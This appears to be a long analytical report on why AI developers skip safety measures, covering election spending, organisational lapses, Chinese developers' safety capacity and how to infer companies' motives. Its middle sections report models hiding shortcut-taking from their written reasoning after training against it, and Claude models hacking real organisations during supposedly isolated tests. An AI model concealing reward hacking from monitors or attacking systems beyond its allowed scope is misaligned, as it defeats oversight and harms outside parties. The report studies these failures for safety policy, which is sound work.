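Leading the Future's largest fight was against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The group spent more than $8 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

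After that, the AI super PACs largely avoided close races. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Its largest bet on a competitive general election race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

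In April the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates, but by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Much of the claimed total may have been pledges that donors did not keep. Whatever the election results, the spending may still have discouraged safety legislation, because a legislator who sees $8 million spent against a politician who wrote a safety law may decide not to write one.

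## Organisational failure where a measure is wanted

Organisational failure occurs when a developer decides to adopt a safety measure and has the people and money for it, but still does not carry it out. In the earlier inequality, the benefits exceed the costs, but the measure is missing. This differs from a lack of capacity, where the company has too few skilled people for even good managers to carry out the measure. It also differs from a quiet decision to do without the measure, though the two can look the same from outside. A case therefore counts as organisational failure only if there is evidence that the developer wanted the measure, such as a written rule, staff assigned to the job, or other work planned as if the measure would be in place.

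### A rule that nobody enforced

Anthropic tries not to train its models on their own written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), because this can make the reasoning unreliable as evidence of misbehaviour, but it has done so by accident several times. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller one in Opus 4.6. Comments on the post add that Opus 4.7 was affected in 7.8% of episodes and Opus 4.8 in far fewer.

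The post suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments (the tasks a model practises on, with their scoring rules), that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for making sure none did. It estimates that one person could have noticed the problem in a few hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough for a process to catch most such errors in advance. The first estimate is plausible, because someone who inspected 100 random episodes would have had a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one of the faulty 8%. The same inspection would probably have missed the smaller error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

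In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames several misconfigurations and messy code that had built up over time. It also admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of them for various faults and returned those to use only after repairs. But in some cases staff dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer.

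The post on Anthropic's errors praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding them. OpenAI then built a tool to detect this kind of training, ran it on past training runs, and found that it had made the same mistake. Until then, neither OpenAI nor the outsiders who praised it knew that the rule had failed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) judges that OpenAI's follow-up work removed about 80% of the resulting concern.

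*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

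Google's run was small and no product came out of it, so that accident probably did little damage. One commenter thought Anthropic's errors were harmless too, because they mostly affected tasks like office work, where the score should depend only on the result. Another replied that a grader could still mark a model down for writing that it planned to cheat. Google's figures make the second view more believable, though they don't prove what happened at Anthropic.

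### Tests that were not sealed off

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Irregular, an outside company, had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Both companies assumed that the tests were isolated, which is good evidence that they wanted isolation, but neither checked that it was in place.

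The first of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed in July that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January case. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic, several ordinary checks could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: confirming before each test that the test environment had no internet access, watching the logs during the test, and reading more of the transcripts afterwards.

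From early April, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic later wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. It suggested that a test containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk, so people may not think of guarding it. This explanation is more convincing than cost, because a company willing to halt most new features would surely have paid someone to check a connection.

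The incidents had causes besides the open connection. In July, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. In its September assessment, it withdrew that judgement because the models had disregarded considerable evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Other rich companies had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

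### Launch dates and departing staff

A developer can skip a safety measure that everybody supports because of a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release. If so, Google finished the tests in time for the launch but not the model card, perhaps because nobody was willing to delay the launch for it.

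Measures can also lapse when the people who ran them leave. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. According to The Next Web, the company also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team, which had lasted 16 months, in February 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, became "chief futurist" and then resigned. Four days later, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was also leaving.

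Heidecke left as OpenAI merged its safety and research work, a change meant to give safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions. It could do so, since a separate team is easy to ignore. These departures make lapses more likely, though they don't show that any particular test or filter stopped working. A new team may not know why its predecessors insisted on a check, and a promise of computing power does little good once the team that was to receive it has gone.

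### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

When leaders knowingly reject a safety team's advice, the cause is their reason for rejecting it, such as cost or competition. The failure is organisational when nobody really decides. For example, if a release goes ahead unless a senior person stops it, a warning that stalls two levels below that person has no effect. Leaders who keep the final say can also use it to be cautious, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

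Five days after OpenAI confirmed that decision, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that the company's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he repeated that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

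Robinson concedes that OpenAI has done well by trial and error, releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. But he objects that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, which doesn't really answer him, since he is criticising the method of improving safeguards after each failure.

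Robinson is one former employee, but he saw a dozen launches from the inside, and he was not the first to complain. When Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike's complaint is about priorities, which leaders choose, while Robinson's is partly about habit, which can persist in a company even if none of its leaders would defend it.

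### How small faults become normal

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite a long-known fault in the booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, which the design did not allow for. The shuttles came back safely, and each time the engineers and managers accepted the damage as a normal risk, a pattern Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

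Something similar may have happened with Claude. Anthropic released earlier models whose system cards described milder forms of the biased reasoning and recklessness behind Claude's hacking incidents. The later behaviour was more severe but, by Anthropic's own account, not a new kind of failure. The pattern is clearer in hindsight, since a system card lists many faults and most never lead to a break-in. Still, documenting a fault can make people feel that they have dealt with it.

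### Ten people on the inside

Sometimes a few employees want a measure that their company does not much care about. Buck Shlegeris imagines such a company in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). It occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger of models that pursue goals of their own, though ten of its staff do. Staff can start projects without much permission, so these ten can install safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate the ten than to fire them.

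Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people inside a company could substantially reduce the danger, and that researchers outside should prepare techniques for them to use. Their measures must use few resources and not make anyone else's work harder, or the company will remove them. He therefore favours methods that one team can run by itself, even if they are complicated for that team.

Several commenters thought he overestimated the ten. He had imagined them with 3% of the company's computing power. One critic suggested perhaps 0.3%, starting from 1% because ten people might be 1% of the researchers, then lowering it because the company would value their work less than other research. For a company that spent $10 billion a year on computing, 3% would be $300 million and 0.3% would be $30 million. The critic thought even $30 million could pay for useful work.

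He objected much more strongly to the idea of measures that burden nobody, and said there were "approximately zero" useful ones. He argued that even asking another team for information takes up its time, and that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving company of more than 1,000 people. He later allowed that monitoring a company's internal use of its models after the fact was a likely exception. Another commenter warned that managers might stop hiring people who worry about such risks.

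The cases of accidental training on written reasoning support the critic. A rule against such training takes few resources, but every team that builds a training environment has to follow it. Ten people reading samples could have discovered the breach, but they could hardly have ordered everyone else to stop changing environments for a month, as Anthropic did.

### Failure or choice

A sceptic could say that weak organisation is itself a choice. Companies that can train frontier models know how to manage complicated projects, and they decide how many people check the work and how much time they get. The sceptic would be partly right. Anthropic chose to build training environments faster than it could vet them, even if it never chose to train on written reasoning. xAI could have rebuilt the safety team that a former employee described as dead.

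A company can choose a pace without foreseeing or wanting everything that goes wrong as a result. One way to tell failure from choice is to check whether the lapses are random or always favour speed. A careless company should sometimes make mistakes that slow it down, such as running a test twice or blocking a harmless release. If its mistakes only ever save time, they may reflect a policy rather than carelessness.

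This test needs care, because people more readily notice mistakes that slow them down. Suppose a company makes 100 random mistakes, of which 50 block someone's work and 50 skip a safety check. Staff complain about the blocks, so the company soon fixes 45 of them, but it notices and fixes only 5 of the skipped checks. Of the 50 mistakes that remain, 45 favour speed, although nobody intended any of them.

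What a company does after it discovers a lapse is better evidence, since it can no longer plead ignorance.

| Lapse | What the developer did next |
|---|---|
| Anthropic trained on written reasoning | Found a small error, missed a larger one, then froze changes for a month |
| Anthropic's hacking tests had internet access | Stopped all such tests the same day, and added checks before resuming |
| OpenAI trained on written reasoning | Found the error with its own new detector, and published an analysis |
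| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | Updated Deep Think in 2026, again without publishing new safety evaluations |

By this standard, the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI look like real failures, although Anthropic needed more than one warning about written reasoning. Google's late or missing documents look more like a choice, because the company knew about the first omission and publishing a test result takes little work.

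Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word that it has repaired a fault. Anthropic, however, signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its hacking incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

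## Safety capacity at newer and following developers

A developer may want a safety measure, manage its staff well and still lack the means to carry it out. For example, to test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the developer needs biologists who can write questions and judge whether the answers would work in a laboratory. It also needs engineers to prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and computing power to run that version many times. Monitoring a popular chatbot requires staff to review suspicious accounts every day. Outside testing requires a qualified tester who is willing to work with the company.

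A following developer, which reaches a given capability some months after the leaders, can do so without building much safety capacity. It can use published training methods, and it may be able to copy a rival's skills by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation could give a company a leader's skills without its safeguards, because the leader's filters are separate programs and its safety tests don't show how a different model behaves. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

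A model's dangerous skills can also grow faster than a developer's safety team. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later, after training the same underlying model further. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 completed 29 in two hours and GLM-5.3 completed 105. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A safety team large enough to test GLM-5.2 could easily have been too small to test GLM-5.3.

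### Staff and computing power

Few figures on safety staffing are public. The clearest is for Grok, whose safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The evidence on Chinese developers is vaguer. The Future of Life Institute describes two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in its security team. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, noted in October 2026 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a new safety department. Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 lists more than 150 authors, so the company has skilled people, but the list doesn't show how many of them work on safety.

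Computing power can be just as scarce. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it could not meet demand, according to Scientific American. A company in that position has to take computing power for safety away from its customers. Anthropic's original filters, with 23.7% overhead, would have cut the requests Moonshot could serve by about 19%, though the later design, which needs less computing power, would have had little effect. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within days so that other companies could run the model. This would ease the shortage, but Moonshot could not filter use of the model on other companies' computers.

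### What Chinese developers promised

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese developer to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic version. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two documents. In both, companies promise to test their own models for severe threats by attacking them, to be open about the models' abilities and limitations, and to set up an organisation that can manage risk. The Chinese version has more about data security and open-source models but does not centre on limits that a model must not cross. Singer suggests that China's government wanted to avoid looking too restrictive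 while promoting AI for economic growth.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that by October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. A reader called the article highly misleading and replied that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the separate Chinese commitments. Both statements could be true, because a company could keep the Chinese commitments without publishing any limits. The disclosures were the companies' own accounts. The evidence on the Seoul commitments is clearer, since Z.ai still had no published safety framework two years after signing.

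The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products and some ability to respond to incidents. It found Alibaba more open than its peers about how often its models misbehave, but listed no progress for DeepSeek.

### Tests by CAICT and Concordia

Outside testers examine Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published results for 15 models in July 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that these tests covered the safety of models that write code. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

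Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so customers cannot avoid the riskiest models, and the developers of those models face little embarrassment. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its list of risks, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

Concordia tests models from 15 named developers around the world. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that risk had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. After launching a second version of the platform on 19 July, it reported that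 its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the method may explain part of that rise, and a severalfold rise in an index does not mean that a catastrophe is several times as likely. But the direction matches Z.ai's own hacking results.

### Why reviewers speak of passivity

Chinese regulation gives developers little reason to build their own capacity for testing severe risks. ChinAI quotes a summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, which says the rules do not require regular attempts to make a frontier model misbehave and instead rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". AI Safety in China pointed out that the country's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements.

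Chinese officials and their advisers discuss the dangers of AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that China's most influential AI standards body published a framework in September 2025 that showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. President Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in a July 2026 speech, but DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that it is unclear whether he meant the term in the same sense as AI safety researchers.

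This helps explain the Future of Life Institute's charge of "complete passivity". If developers wait for the government to tell them which dangers to look for, while the government waits for their reports, neither will look. A Chinese equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute could break this deadlock, but the country's closest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had no dedicated staff or budget of its own when Elmgren and colleagues examined it.

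### Was capacity really missing?

Developers in China had guidance available. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia published a full framework for managing severe risks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework, partly with Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

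A Chinese developer could have learned how to write such a framework from Shanghai AI Lab's example, in Chinese and for free. But the lab has state support and no chatbot business comparable to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's, so its example does not show that a commercial developer could easily follow one.

Companies with fairly modest resources have also published safety frameworks. METR counts Cohere and the coding start-up Magic among them, while DeepSeek, Mistral and the much larger Alibaba had none by June 2026. Cohere came last in SaferAI's academic study, which suggests that publishing a framework is only a first step. Still, if Magic could write one, so can any company able to train a leading model. Money increases safety capacity only if a company's leaders decide to spend it on safety. xAI, for example, had ample computing power but almost no safety staff.

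### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai's handling of its two latest models is the best test of whether a following developer can build safety capacity quickly. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested. GLM-5.2 may have resisted manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

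When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai described its protections as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay an open release.

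In Z.ai's own tests, DeepSeek's August model scored 83.3% at finding software flaws, almost the same as GLM-5.3's 84.5%. If Wagner is right, DeepSeek had not publicly delayed any release for safety reasons. The two models may differ more in their ability to exploit flaws, which is the more dangerous skill, but the comparison suggests that companies with similar abilities were making different choices.

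Z.ai also has plenty of expertise in security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and said its models had discovered more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A company with these skills can judge whether its model would be dangerous if an attacker used it. Z.ai had published a hacking score for GLM-5 only as a measure of skill, but it treated such scores for GLM-5.3 as a reason to wait. A shortage of security specialists therefore probably doesn't explain the earlier omission. A shortage of biology specialists may still explain weaker safeguards in that field, where Z.ai has shown no comparable expertise.

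Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, concludes that outsiders cannot judge how much the delay achieved. The model card gives results on 16 tests of ability but none on whether the safeguards work. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August and acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify them. The licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai safety review before they sell access to the model, but an attacker who downloads a copy faces no such check. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts the delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which let only registered organisations use their most capable hacking models.

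Z.ai may also have wanted to reassure the government. Reuters had reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as a ban on public release (CNAS, 2026). A developer that wanted to keep publishing its weights had good reason to look responsible, though this motive would not make its tests any less real.

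### What a newcomer can borrow

| Measure | What a developer can borrow | What it must supply itself |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published frameworks to adapt | Managers with the authority to enforce it |
| Hacking tests | Shared tests such as CyberGym, and software such as Inspect | Computing power, and specialists to interpret the results |
| Biology tests | Published question sets | Biologists, and laboratory partners for stronger tests |
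| Input and output filters | Published designs and open filter models | Tuning for its own model and users, and staff to review alarms |
| Monitoring and bans | Very little | Staff on duty every day |
| Weight security | RAND's published advice | Secure equipment, and limits on its own employees' access |

A lack of capacity cannot fully explain why a developer omits every measure in this table. The developer could copy a framework in weeks and run a shared hacking test in days, as Z.ai did. Lack of capacity is a much more plausible reason for omitting biology tests and round-the-clock monitoring, which depend on people whom a small company may struggle to hire.

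Politics makes it harder for developers to get outside help with testing. In March 2025, the US put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main centres for AI safety work, on a trade blacklist. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and colleagues expect it to discourage cooperation. Open weights partly help, because anyone can test the model without the developer's involvement. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, but finished 22 days after the model came out, too late to influence the release.

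### How far behind the followers are

CAISI's results give a rough measure of how long other developers take to match the leading companies' capabilities. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, it judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February 2026.

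The gap also varies by hacking skill. GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the best American models at finding flaws, but on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Kimi K3 was further behind. American and British government testers ran it on ExploitBench's 41 tasks in July, and it never executed arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average.

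If followers are four to six months behind the leading companies, even perfect safeguards at those companies alone would delay public access to a dangerous skill by only that long. Defenders can use the time to repair software, which is one purpose of giving vetted organisations early access to models like Mythos.

A following developer may not have enough time to build a safety team after a leader announces a dangerous capability. Suppose recruiting and preparing a biology testing team takes nine months, and the developer is six months behind the leader. If it starts hiring at the announcement, its own model will reach that capability three months before the team is ready. If it is four months behind, the team will be five months late. To have the team ready in time, the developer has to start hiring before anyone has built a model that makes the need obvious.

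## Inferring real reasons and the leading cause at each developer

A developer that omits a safety measure rarely admits that it doesn't care about the danger. Blaming competition sounds much better, and a developer can do that whether its real reason is competition, cost or indifference. Outsiders can't easily check the explanation because they never see what the developer would have done without rivals.

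Staff also have reasons to be vague. Buck Shlegeris points out that employees would make their company sound reckless if they accurately described how little delay it would accept. He thinks safety advocates outside the companies also avoid the subject, partly because they fear that talking openly about easy measures would lower expectations. In his view, people therefore focus too much on demanding safeguards that companies are unlikely to adopt.

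Leaders' statements can change as their interests change. The Future of Life Institute records that Sam Altman urged US senators in 2023 to require licences and outside audits for AI developers. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may simply have changed his mind, but a licensing rule would also have cost OpenAI more by then.

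In July 2026 the institute concluded that reassuring messages from leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The institute is not neutral, since it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios notes, and several of its reviewers share that concern. But its evidence includes the companies' positions on particular laws, which anyone can check.

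### Evidence that is costly to fake

Evidence of a developer's motives is more useful if faking it would be expensive. The table starts with the most expensive kind.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that gives up money or time | The money or time itself | The developer may also have had a commercial reason |
| Sworn testimony and internal documents in court | Lying under oath is a crime, and many documents predate the dispute | Each side's lawyers choose what to show |
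| Leaked documents | The writers would have to mislead their own colleagues or allies | A draft may not be final, and the leaker chooses what to release |
| Named staff who resign | Pay, shares and perhaps future jobs | They saw only part of the company and may hold a grudge |
| Lobbying | Money and political goodwill | A company can act through a trade group, or oppose a bill because of its details |
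| Public statements and anonymous claims | Almost nothing | People say what suits them |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in the top row, although the company also had a commercial reason for it.

One witness can give both strong and weak evidence. In spring 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all", according to the Future of Life Institute. The warning suited his case, so it is weak evidence of xAI's priorities. He also admitted that xAI distils OpenAI's models, according to MIT Technology Review, which the institute cites. He had no obvious reason to invent that, and it fits a company that is struggling to catch up. A lawsuit's opening complaint is much weaker evidence than testimony, because a plaintiff can file it before proving anything in it.

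### Four tests

Four questions help to separate competition from the other causes:

1. Does the developer adopt measures that cost almost nothing?
2. Does it adopt measures once the law binds its rivals too?
3. Does it support rules that would bind them all?
4. Does it fix failures when someone shows them to it?

A well-run developer held back only by competition should pass all four tests.

Among the measures that take little effort, the clearest failure is that only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. California law already requires large developers to report critical incidents, so a company rule would add very little work for OpenAI. Google DeepMind has written only that it "aims" to tell the authorities if a model poses a serious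 unmitigated risk to the public.

When a developer adopts a measure because a law is coming into force, this is weak evidence that competition had held it back, since the threat of a penalty could explain the change equally well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and as with OpenAI's text watermark, either explanation may have applied. A developer's decision to leave a measure out is more informative when the law binds everyone, because domestic competition can no longer explain it.

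Someone who supports AI regulation can sincerely oppose a particular bill. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), wants strong federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. A developer's record across several bills is therefore better evidence of its real reasons than its position on one.

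The fourth test mainly separates organisational failure from choice, as with Anthropic's repairs to its training environments and Google's repeated omission of safety results. Outside pressure can also produce a quick repair. After a backlash against silently rejecting or downgrading users' requests on national security grounds, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell users when it did so (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

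### A worked inference

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer neglects safety mainly because of competition, and a 40% chance that the main reason is ideology. The developer then refuses a measure that costs nothing and gives rivals no advantage. The observer thinks a developer motivated by competition would refuse such a measure 10% of the time, perhaps through carelessness, while one motivated by ideology would refuse it 60% of the time.

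| | Competition | Ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the refusal | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of refusing the measure | 10% | 60% |
| Probability of this cause and a refusal | 6% | 24% |
| Probability after the refusal | 20% | 80% |

The third row is the product of the first two. The total probability of a refusal is 30%, and competition accounts for 6 of those 30 points, so the probability of competition after a refusal is 20%. If the developer had adopted the measure instead, the same method would have raised the probability of competition to 77%.

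The result depends heavily on the chance that an ideological developer would refuse. A 60% chance makes sense for an owner who is hostile to safety work in general. But an owner who objects only to censorship has no reason to refuse a whistleblowing policy, so the chance might be 10%, the same as for competition. The refusal would then leave the original 60% and 40% unchanged.

The calculation also gives no probability to any cause the observer left out. Suppose the starting probabilities are 50% for competition, 30% for ideology and 20% for organisational failure, and a disorganised company would fail to adopt the measure half the time. After a refusal, competition falls to about 15%, while ideology rises to 55% and organisational failure to 30%.

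A second refusal would reduce the original 20% to 4% if the two refusals were independent, but they often aren't. One overworked legal department could be responsible for both a missing whistleblowing policy and a missing rule on reporting incidents, so an observer shouldn't count each missing document as separate evidence.

### Positions on AI laws

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside evaluations and incident reports. Its successor, SB 53, was narrower. KQED reported that it would make the biggest AI companies disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also address frontier model safety. The Future of Life Institute's record of company positions covers these four measures and federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by national ones.

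| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Federal preemption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | None | None recorded | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Groups with ties to Google opposed | Trade group opposed | Wanted federal leadership on some issues |
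| Meta | Opposed | None | Opposed through affiliated groups | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported | None | None | None | None |

Anthropic has the strongest record of supporting rules that would bind all developers. It endorsed SB 53 in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), although it would have preferred a federal law, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill. In December 2025 it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Two months later it gave $20 million to Public First, while the rival network Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

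Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence than its donation, which cost it money. Anthropic had published a safety framework since 2023, and the law mainly required other developers to do the same. A company can have purely commercial reasons to support a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself.

OpenAI's record is mixed. It opposed SB 1047, which would have bound its main American rivals too, so fear of losing business to them doesn't explain its opposition well. Fear of Chinese rivals explains it better. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois, according to Munis (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. It later endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic also supported.

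OpenAI has also proposed federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covered preempting state laws in far more detail than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. A company that mainly wanted to restrain its rivals would presumably have worked out the restraints in more detail. But OpenAI might also reasonably want to avoid complying with many different state laws.

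The super PAC money is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because it came from the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any super PACs.

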